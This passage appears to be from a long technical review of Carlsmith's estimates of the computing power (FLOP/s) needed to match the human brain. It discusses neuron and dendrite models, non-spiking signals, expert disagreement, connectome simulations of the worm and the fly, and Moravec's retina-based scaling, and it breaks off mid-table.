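Carlsmith judged that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require, and used the computing power it would need as the top of his range. One of his reasons was that simpler models had predicted neurons' spikes fairly well. In 2005 Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner used an extended integrate-and-fire model to predict 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. Naud and Gerstner later reviewed tests of simple models against real cells in a dish. The models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60 to 100% in one class of inhibitory neuron.

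In the tests on real cells, experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so a model's success is weak evidence that it can leave dendrites out. Detailed models are also imperfect substitutes for real neurons, and nobody can yet measure the full pattern of inputs that a neuron receives in a living brain.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how accurate the predictions need to be. If the brain uses only the average rate of firing, a model can mistime individual spikes without harm. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman added one spike to a simulation with millions of them, and the whole network's firing pattern reorganised within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts the timing of spikes, which suggests that they don't usually depend on exact timing. But some senses do use it, as when a barn owl locates a sound. Carlsmith guessed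 that rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

The best test of a model neuron would be to put it into a circuit and see whether the circuit still did its job, but neuroscientists know the job of very few circuits. One exception is a group of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms of a crustacean's stomach muscles. Single-compartment models reproduce those rhythms, and very different settings of the synapses and membranes can produce nearly the same rhythm. Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautioned that its biological machinery also smooths the change from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to capture. The few circuits that researchers understand may also be unusually simple. Carlsmith thought ease of access explained researchers' success with these circuits at least as well as simplicity did, because the inputs of a sensory or motor circuit are easier to identify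 and control than those of a cell deep in the cortex.

He found further support in artificial networks, which perform complex tasks with very simple units. Engineers can often swap one nonlinear function for another in these units, so the exact function may matter less than having one at all. Christiano added that he could not easily describe any computation that benefits from a property of the Hodgkin-Huxley model that simpler building blocks lack. However, simple units could be this powerful even if real neurons are more complicated.

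The ceiling of 10^17 FLOP/s is best understood as 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, which a modeller could use in any way. The single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model has no dendrites, so it isn't enough evidence by itself that this much computing power would suffice.

### What dendrites might add

A point neuron model treats dendrites as wires that carry each input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. But in real dendrites, inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than their sum, and some branches produce spikes of their own. In living animals, Moore and colleagues (2017) measured dendritic spikes five times as often as spikes in the cell body during deep sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the brain's energy use. The brain is unlikely to use that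 much energy on spikes that do nothing, but their energy use doesn't show how much computation is needed to model them.

Dario Amodei argued that many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. He suggested that the tree structure of dendrites limits the number of these groups. Each input joins one branch and each branch joins the next, so there can't be more groups than inputs.

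Carlsmith illustrated the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allowed 1 FLOP for an addition and a generous 10 for a nonlinear function:

- Point neuron: 1,000 additions + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
- Neuron with 10 dendritic sub-units: 10 × (100 additions + 10) + 10 additions at the cell body + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Each sub-unit adds 11 FLOP, with 10 for its nonlinear function and 1 for adding its output at the cell body. Even with one sub-unit for every input, this would add 11,000 FLOP, about 11 times as many as the point neuron uses.

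The argument fails if sub-units can share inputs freely, because in a fully connected network, where every unit receives every input, the number of additions grows much faster than the number of units. A tree structure prevents such free sharing, though spikes that travel back through the dendrites can carry some information between branches. The argument also depends on each nonlinear function taking little computation. Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded that small networks of sub-units settle the question, and he pointed out that some receptors act slowly enough to make a neuron's response depend on its recent past.

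There is a further condition, which matters more for the estimate. The toy sum assumes that a model adds all 1,000 inputs at every time-step, and the synaptic budget doesn't. At an average rate of 1 Hz, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to add. If the model must still calculate every dendritic function each millisecond, 100 sub-units take 1,100 FLOP. The dendrites then need about 1,000 times as much computation as the synapses do. For the whole brain:

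- 10 sub-units per neuron: about 10^16 FLOP/s
- 100 sub-units per neuron: about 10^17 FLOP/s
- 1,000 sub-units per neuron: about 10^18 FLOP/s

Under Amodei's argument, the compute required therefore stays below the ceiling only if a neuron has fewer than about 100 sub-units, or if a model can update them less often than once a millisecond. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a few sub-units would be enough.

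### A seven-layer network for one neuron

In 2020 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London circulated a result that implied a figure far above 10^17. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of the cortex, with its dendrites divided into many compartments. They fed random spikes into its 1,278 input channels and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the output spikes every millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's output from its input.

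A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to a sliding window of recent input, gave a good fit, but fully connected networks did not. The convolutional network had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

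The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, a type of receptor for excitatory signals. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage and lasts a relatively long time, so one input can change the effect of the next. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed this voltage-dependent current from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and each filter spans 35 time-steps:

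- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

That makes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Beniaguev told him the figure looked about right. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, above the 10^21 that the review considers unlikely to be necessary.

The first layer takes more than 60% of this computation because it processes 35 milliseconds of input from every channel again at every step. A one-layer network with the same window and width would therefore still need more than half as much computation. The number of layers may indicate how complicated a neuron's response is, but it is a poor guide to how many FLOP the network needs.

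Carlsmith took the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but gave it little weight, for three reasons. It came from a single unpublished study. The study aimed to reproduce the voltage and every spike with high precision, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues thought this likely and released their data so that others could look for one.

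He also warned against assuming that a neuron can do everything done by the network needed to predict its behavior. For example, it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer.

### Smaller networks for the same neuron

One objection to the study was that it was unpublished, but the journal *Neuron* published it in 2021 as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. The search for a smaller network succeeded in 2023, when Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues fitted a new kind of model to the same data in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. The model has 20 memory units, each fading at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network updates the memory based on its contents and the current inputs. The memory already summarises the past 35 milliseconds, so the model doesn't have to process them again.

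This model exceeded an AUC of 0.991, the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had considered sufficient, with 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 10 million. A variant called Branch-ELM, which first adds up neighbouring inputs along 45 artificial branches, needed only 8,104. The smallest version that Spieler and colleagues report above 0.991 had 5,329 parameters and scored 0.9915.

The published layer sizes make it possible to redo the calculation for the whole brain. In the 53,000-parameter model, 1,278 inputs and 20 memory units feed 40 hidden units, which feed back into the memory, and the memory feeds two outputs:

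(1,278 + 20) × 40 + 40 × 20 + 20 × 2 = 52,760 multiplications per millisecond

The model takes about 10^5 FLOP per millisecond, or 10^8 FLOP/s, counting one addition for each multiplication. The same method gives the figures for the other models below. The Branch-ELM figures also include 4 FLOP per millisecond for each artificial synapse, to make the effect of past spikes fade and to add up each branch.

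| Model fitted to the simulated neuron | Parameters | FLOP per ms | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 10^5 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2.5 × 10^4 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
| Smallest accurate Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.6 × 10^4 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

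A more efficient program could reduce the last two figures. All the synapses in these models fade at the same rate, so a program can add up the spikes arriving on each branch and then apply the fading once per branch. These additions happen only when spikes arrive, and the estimate for synapses already counts them. The remaining computation is roughly 5,000 to 7,000 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or 5 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

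The figure of 10^21 now has little support, because better-designed models of the same simulated neuron need 200 to 4,000 times less computation. Carlsmith was right to expect a smaller network, but even the lowest of these estimates is about five times his upper limit of 10^17.

Applying these per-neuron figures to all 10^11 neurons probably overestimates the computing power needed, because layer 5 pyramidal neurons exist only in the cortex. If only the cortex's 16 billion neurons need such models, the two versions that need less computation come to about 10^17 FLOP/s. The remaining neurons would add only about 10^15 FLOP/s if Izhikevich's model is enough for them, but it may not be, since some cells outside the cortex also have elaborate dendrites.

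The same data are also the hardest test for models that need little compute. Spieler and colleagues found that a standard integrate-and-fire model scored an AUC of only 0.9117, and its typical error in the voltage was more than three times that of the smallest accurate Branch-ELM. They suspected that their fitted integrate-and-fire models never reached the firing threshold, so a better fit may be possible. They did not report a fit for Izhikevich's model. Still, a version of their own model with one memory unit and no hidden layer reached only 0.9255, and accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory units. A point neuron evidently can't reproduce this simulated cell to the millisecond. How much that matters depends on how much of that precision the brain's tasks use.

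The results support one part of Amodei's argument. Adding up the inputs on each branch hardly reduced accuracy, as long as neighbouring inputs on the simulated dendrite stayed together. A strict tree of 45 branches, at 11 FLOP each, would take about 500 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. But Branch-ELM takes over ten times as much, even in its lower-compute form, because every branch feeds every hidden unit and the memory feeds back in. Removing the hidden layer from the original 53,000-parameter model made its predictions much worse, though nobody has shown that a tree-shaped model with a little memory couldn't match it.

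### Teaching one neuron to recognise digits

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: trying to teach a layer 5 neuron to classify handwritten digits, which should be possible if it has the abilities of a seven-layer network. Carlsmith agreed that success at a task thought to require a very large network would be very strong evidence that simple models are inadequate. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

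Related experiments have used simulations and tested something easier or different. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) applied a simple learning rule to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 neuron. The rule comes from the perceptron, a single artificial unit that adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold. The simulated neuron had to sort 100, 1,000 or 2,000 patterns into two classes and tell two noisy patterns apart. Success at a perceptron's task would show that a neuron with complicated dendrites can do what a point neuron does, but not that it can do more.

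Spieler and colleagues trained their model to add two spoken digits, which it received in succession as spikes on 700 channels. The model outperformed an LSTM with five times as many parameters. But the model had 186,000 parameters, over three times as many as it needed to imitate the simulated neuron, and smaller versions did worse. It also learned by a method that neuroscientists don't consider biologically plausible. Spieler and colleagues cautioned against drawing conclusions from the model about what a real neuron can learn.

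### Human neurons

Human pyramidal neurons may be more complicated than those of the animals used for most models. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) reviewed models based on human tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours, in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. Most of these models represent cells in layers 2 and 3, which are unusually thick in the human cortex.

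The review describes a 2024 preprint in which Aizenbud and colleagues repeated Beniaguev's approach on detailed simulations of human and rat neurons. They trained convolutional networks of varying depth, all 128 units wide. The review compares two representative layer 2/3 cells, one human and one rat, and networks of every depth predicted the human cell less accurately. Aizenbud and colleagues attributed the difference to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

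This result supports raising the estimate, but not by any particular amount, because a lower AUC for a network of fixed size doesn't show how many more FLOP an accurate model would need. Convolutional networks were also a very inefficient way to imitate the layer 5 cell, so using them may overstate the computation needed to model the human one. The two lines of research aren't independent, since Segev and London worked on the 2020 study, the preprint and the review.

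Other findings in the review allow a rough calculation. Eyal and colleagues (2018) counted how many NMDA spikes, which are local surges of voltage that NMDA receptors produce, a simulated neuron could have at the same time without one setting off another. The human neuron could have about 25, and the rat neuron 14. If each of those 25 regions acts as one sub-unit in Amodei's tree and needs 11 FLOP every millisecond, the cost for the whole brain is:

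25 × 11 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 2.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Gidon and colleagues (2020) found that some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A point neuron can't perform this operation, called XOR, but a model with a few extra sub-units can. The finding therefore rules out the point neuron as a full description of these cells, but it adds little to the computing power needed to model them, which stays within the range for firing decisions.

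The calculation leaves out any memory each region keeps from one millisecond to the next, although memory accounted for much of the success of the layer 5 models. It also assumes that NMDA spikes are typical of human neurons, but Shapira and colleagues note that researchers aren't certain all human neurons have them.

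## Other signals in the brain and the neuroscientists' disagreement

Neurons also affect one another in ways other than spikes. They release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells. They pass current directly to each other through channels called gap junctions, and their activity creates weak electric fields. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, send chemical signals too. Some of these signals clearly affect behaviour, but Carlsmith expected them to add little to an estimate of the computing power needed that already covers spikes and learning.

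He compared each signal with ordinary spiking on four points. A slow signal allows fewer useful steps per second. A signal that spreads to a whole group of cells leaves less for a model to track than a message to one cell. A rare signal needs few updates. A signal that researchers have produced only in tissue in a dish may play no part in how the brain performs tasks. He found these considerations suggestive but not conclusive, since a slow signal can still have complicated effects.

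| Signal | Speed | Spatial precision | How common | Evidence that tasks depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides and other modulators | Hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | Mostly groups of cells | Very common, though some releases are rare | Strong |
| Glia | About 100 ms for some responses, seconds for others | Can respond to a single synapse | About one glial cell per neuron | Moderate |
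| Gap junctions | A fraction of a millisecond | One cell to another | Rarer than chemical synapses | Some, but apparently a lesser role |
| Electric fields | Unclear | Groups of cells | Unclear | Weak |
| Graded signals in axons | 15 ms to minutes | Single axons and synapses | Unclear | Good in some species and settings |
| Blood flow | Hundreds of milliseconds | Thousands of cells | Unclear | Weak |

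### Chemical messages to many cells

Leng and Ludwig estimated in 2008 that a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle of neuropeptide. Suppose, generously, that every synapse in the brain released peptides at that rate. The number of vesicles would be:

(10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second) ÷ 400 = 2.5 × 10^10 to 2.5 × 10^12 per second

Modeling peptides would therefore take as much computation as modeling synaptic transmission only if one vesicle took 400 times as many FLOP to model as one spike.

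That margin is less safe than it looks. Peptides can last for minutes and reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away, and a sphere of human cortex 200 micrometres in radius holds about 1,000 neurons. A program that updated each of those neurons for every vesicle would use up the whole margin. The saving comes from tracking local concentrations instead of vesicles. As an illustration, take a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, divide it into cubes 100 micrometres wide, and follow 50 peptides ten times a second. Allow 10 FLOP to update each concentration and 1 FLOP for its effect on each neuron:

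- Concentrations: 1.5 × 10^9 cubes × 50 × 10 × 10 = 7.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s
- Effects on neurons: 10^11 neurons × 50 × 10 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The total is above the lowest estimate for synapses but small beside 10^15.

Anthony Zador believed that global signals may be very important to how a model works yet add little computation, because a signal that goes everywhere takes fewer bits to specify (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, 2019). Eve Marder, who studies a crustacean circuit that responds to some thirty modulators, was less comfortable with this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she pointed out that a larger release of a modulator travels further, so the area affected is not fixed. She also objected to treating the chemical background as constant while computing only the fast signals,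 because slow processes keep changing the conditions under which fast ones operate, and fast ones influence the slow ones in turn.

Updating the concentrations ten times a second answers part of her objection. It doesn't address Adam Marblestone's suggestion, in Open Philanthropy's notes, that peptides might be so numerous and interact in such complex ways that they need a lot of computation despite being slow. If each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 peptides had its own effect on every neuron, the second line above would rise to about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That would add a lot to a central estimate but still be within Carlsmith's range.

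### Glia, gap junctions and weaker candidates

Textbooks long put the ratio of glial cells to neurons at ten to one, but better counts have lowered it to about one to one. If a glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, including glia would at most double the estimate of the computation needed. Konrad Kording used the same factor of two in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), and added that it wouldn't matter because estimates were probably already wrong by so many orders of magnitude. Energy use suggests that glia add even less, since Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

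Zador thought glia unlikely to matter to the brain's computing. That is hard to reconcile with what Mu and colleagues (2019) found in zebrafish. Astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glia, accumulated evidence that the fish's current actions were failing and then triggered a change in behaviour. Astrocytes may also have more connections than neurons, so an average per cell could be misleading. But even a model that updated the astrocyte contact at every synapse ten times a second would make only 10^15 to 10^16 updates a second.

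Gap junctions fit Carlsmith's argument worst, because they are fast and precise. Chris Eliasmith told him that a model can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time-step instead of at every spike. With one-millisecond steps and chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second, gap junctions would dominate the compute estimate unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. For 10^14 to 10^15 chemical synapses, that threshold is only one to ten gap junctions per neuron.

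Barak Pearlmutter nevertheless considered gap junctions easy to model, for three reasons given in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019): there are few of them, they respond roughly in proportion to the voltage across them, and they involve no time delays. Stephen Larson, who worked on the worm simulation project OpenWorm, however, thought they can contribute to nonlinear and nearly chaotic dynamics. Carlsmith sided with the low estimate, mainly because experts seemed to treat gap junctions as minor. That is a weak reason to dismiss a signal that passes the tests of speed and precision.

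The case for counting electric fields is weaker. They shift a neuron's membrane potential by less than half a millivolt, and it needs a shift of about 15 to reach threshold. Pearlmutter expected that a single number could represent their effect on thousands of synapses. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that a model that had to include the fields would need to divide the space around the cells into small elements, which could take a lot of computation.

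Axons can also transmit more than whether a spike occurred. The size and duration of a spike can alter how much neurotransmitter it releases, and some neurons in early sensory systems and in invertebrates release neurotransmitter continuously without spiking. Carlsmith said he felt neither informed nor clear about these effects, and again relied on the fact that the field pays them little attention. Blood flow, the last candidate, acts on groups of thousands of cells, and Larson compared it to the heat from a processor.

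### The mechanistic total

Carlsmith added nothing for other signals, so his total combines the budgets for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning, each of which has an upper end of 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding the upper ends would give about 3 × 10^17, but he considered that misleadingly precise and kept the total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The three ranges are similar because he didn't derive them independently. He started from the synaptic budget and noted that it would also cover several neuron models and some models of learning, so the similarity isn't extra evidence for the total.

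Besides the reasons already covered, such as a possible need to update every synapse each millisecond, the total could be too low because the brain may need shorter time steps. Some neurons in the barn owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. If the whole brain needed steps that short, Izhikevich's neuron model would take about 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15. But such precision may be confined to a few circuits, or come from combining many less precise inputs.

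The brain may also do some things with far fewer resources than a digital computer needs. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that digital computers are fast and reliable because their computations don't depend on most of what happens physically inside them, whereas evolution had no reason to leave such processes unused. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells build proteins using at most about ten times the minimum energy physically required for the computation involved. The best supercomputers are much further from their minimum. Neuroscientists may have missed comparable sophistication in neurons because their instruments couldn't detect it.

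Carlsmith argued that the many possible reasons for a higher figure are correlated. If synapses perform computations that no simple model can capture, dendrites probably do as well. The chance that at least one of the reasons is right is therefore lower than it would be if they were independent.

Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower total more convincing. One is that groups of neurons may act together to represent a few variables. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons stays close to a space of about ten dimensions. A model of those ten variables might need far less computation than a model of every cell. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further work. But variables that describe a network's past activity may not be enough to compute what it will do next.

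He also tried the mechanistic method on a chip whose true capacity is known. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick:

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10^14, so the method's estimate is 200,000 times too high. An estimate based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason, if the brain's useful operations take place at a higher level. But Carlsmith acknowledged that a model built without understanding the system might also fail to do its job, however much computing power it used.

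Leaving out parts of the brain reduces the estimate less. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have normal or only mildly impaired intelligence. But the estimate has to cover every task, including those that need fine movement, and the cerebellum has only about 10% of the brain's mass. Leaving it out probably wouldn't change the total by a factor of ten.

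### What the experts thought

The experts' figures differ by much more than the signals above could explain. Some experts gave only FLOP per spike, or a multiple of a simple model's compute. The table multiplies those figures by 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

| Expert | Basis | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | 10^10 neurons in the cortex, 1,000 connections each, one spike a second | 10^13 |
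| Richards | About 1 FLOP per spike, plus ten times as much for learning | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Pearlmutter | 100 FLOP per spike, doubled for learning | 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 |
| Kording | Simple neurons firing at 10 Hz, or each neuron as a three-layer network | 10^15 or 10^20 |
| Jonas | Dendrites might add 1 to 5 orders of magnitude | 10^14 to 10^20 |
| De Schutter | Too little known to limit the relevant detail | No figure |

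Zador compared the task with building a new car modelled on an existing one. The builder needs an engine and wheels but not the same thread on every bolt, whereas a mechanic repairing the old car needs exactly the right bolt. He thought integrate-and-fire neurons were adequate, and believed that a handful of artificial neurons could replace a biological one with all its dendrites. He had started from the opposite hypothesis when he worked on dendrites for his doctorate. He told Open Philanthropy that gut feeling and scientific aesthetic were central to his views.

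Eliasmith bases his support for simple models on his own large simulations. Pearlmutter supports them more tentatively. He began by saying "the truth is: we don't know", and suspected that neuroscientists lack knowledge of the brain's organising principles more than of its low-level details.

Erik De Schutter drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), he argued that many common simplifications are habits without a solid scientific foundation, and that simplifying a mechanism before understanding it is dangerous. He said that evolution works by adding complexity. A part with a unique function is a liability because one mutation can disable it and make the whole system fail, so evolved systems have parts with overlapping functions.

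This argument may apply more to understanding brains than to replacing them. If the overlap exists so that animals survive mutations, software could do without some of it because software doesn't have to evolve. De Schutter himself thought AI systems could in principle work quite unlike brains. But Marder gave a reason for keeping the overlap, based on the hypothesis that neurons have many ion channels with similar functions because these help a circuit move smoothly between states.

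Her main objection is that when a circuit's job is unknown, nobody can tell whether a simplification has lost something essential. Larson's worry about gap junctions and Shaul Druckmann's doubts about dendrites are more specific. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. He also suspected that researchers are too quick to believe the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning.

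Besides his argument about ion channels, Kording had a hunch that a model must divide each neuron into pieces of about ten micrometres, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments. A single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so with 100 to 1,000 compartments each the total would be about 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. That is close to the high figure he reached by treating each neuron as a small network. He didn't commit himself to that figure, and told Open Philanthropy that the various approaches differ by something like ten orders of magnitude.

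#### Who has to prove what

Zador thinks anyone who wants to add a detail to the model should show that it matters, while De Schutter thinks anyone who wants to leave one out should show that it doesn't. Zador's rule suits engineers, who can try a simple model and see whether it works, but biologists who assume simplicity may never find the mechanism. A forecaster can't adopt either rule as a default and has to judge how likely it is that the details matter. De Schutter's agnosticism is a good reason for a wide range of estimates, especially at the top, but it gives no particular reason to raise the middle of the range.

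Carlsmith's use of expert opinion has a weakness here. He thought that a substantial fraction, and perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists who had "formed positive opinions" on the question would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than the brain's tasks need. This excludes agnostics like De Schutter. His case for ignoring the other signals rests on a similar impression, which readers can't check because it came partly from comments he didn't publish. He also admitted that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures.

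The experts have biases of their own. Zador observed that people trained in biology are more inclined to include biological detail. Kording thought people in general often take a position without much evidence if it makes their own research more important. That gives experimentalists who study dendrites a motive to think dendrites matter, and researchers who build networks of simple units a motive to think the opposite. A larger or better-chosen panel would reduce selection bias but wouldn't supply the missing data.

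### Whole nervous systems: the worm and the fly

A model of an entire nervous system that behaved like the animal would be better evidence than intuition. No such model exists yet for the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a recent model that connects the worm's nervous system to a body and an environment, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and isn't a complete digital copy.

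Jonas and De Schutter might take the long wait as a sign of hidden complexity, but Marblestone doubted that it was. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he attributes the wait to the difficulty of finding the right parameters. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is. He also saw no reason why an animal that mostly swims around and follows food should need much computation.

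The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons but has turned out to be easier in one respect. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons of the adult brain using its connectome, the map of all its connections. Every cell is an integrate-and-fire unit whose voltage leaks back towards rest. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The model has one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

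When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that Shiu and colleagues set the free parameter so that sugar would drive that neuron. The success is therefore partly built in, though the shuffled runs still show that the wiring matters.

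In a harder test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate each of 106 cell types in the feeding region of living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%. Its detection rate is more informative: it identified 10 of the 14 types that triggered extension, with one false positive.

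Some of the model's wrong predictions seem to come from signals it leaves out. It predicted that a cell type called Usnea plays no part in feeding, but it does. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they suppressed a gene needed to make them in those cells, and this had the same effect on the flies as silencing the cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) points out that the model also leaves out gap junctions and spontaneous firing. Without spontaneous firing, a cell that inhibits others has no activity to suppress unless something else is exciting them, which probably explains another wrong prediction.

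Others have since reused the model with mixed results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a companion study in which the model helped identify two ways flies stop walking. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* applies the model's parameters, without retuning, to a connectome that includes the nerve cord. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues, partly reproduced 3, and failed on 2. That version used its own cut-off for weak connections and reversed the sign of 44 neurons' output, so not all the failures count against the original model. It also adds odour learning, using components from neither the connectome nor the original model.

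The fly model needs very little computation. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which ran a version on a brain-inspired chip, gives two equations per neuron. Solving them takes about 6 FLOP per step, including the check against the threshold. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds:

- Fly: 139,000 neurons × 10,000 steps × 6 FLOP = about 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s
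- Human: 10^11 neurons × 10,000 steps × 6 FLOP = 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The human figure, which excludes synapses and learning, is well within the range for firing decisions. The fly results make it more credible that simple neurons can carry a signal correctly from the senses to the muscles if they are wired correctly. But the sugar experiment involves only a few hundred active neurons and an innate reflex, so it is much weaker evidence about tasks that people spend years learning.

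## Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids having to decide which details of a neuron matter. If a computer program already does the job of some region of the brain, its FLOP/s are enough for that region, whatever the neurons in it are doing. One division then gives an estimate for the whole brain:

brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s ÷ region's share of the brain

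If a program running on 10^10 FLOP/s could replace 1% of the brain, replacing the whole brain would take 10^12 FLOP/s. This holds only if the program does everything that 1% does, and if the rest of the brain needs about as much computing power for its size. "Size" can mean mass, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use, and the estimate depends on which measure the forecaster picks.

Carlsmith tried the method on two regions, the retina and the visual cortex. The retina is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. The visual cortex is much less well understood, but computers had become good at one of its functions, recognising objects.

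### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons make up the optic nerve. Hans Moravec assumed that each ganglion cell reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and that the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

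10^6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions per second

Hans Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Such programs would count under Carlsmith's question, which is only about performance.

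Moravec had a second argument for the same total. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, so a computer with that much memory would run at 10^14 instructions per second. This argument gives the total only weak support, because Moravec explained the ratio by what customers find convenient and gave examples of machines that depart from it, such as audio processors and time-lapse security cameras.

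The main problem with the retina figure is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, adapt to very different levels of light, and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points. Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, so the doubt is mostly about how much computing power the omitted functions would add.

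### How much of the brain is a retina?

Moravec didn't always scale by size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later preferred size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so he thought that counting them as average neurons would overstate the retina's share. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith worked out the answer on each basis:

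| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Brain total from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
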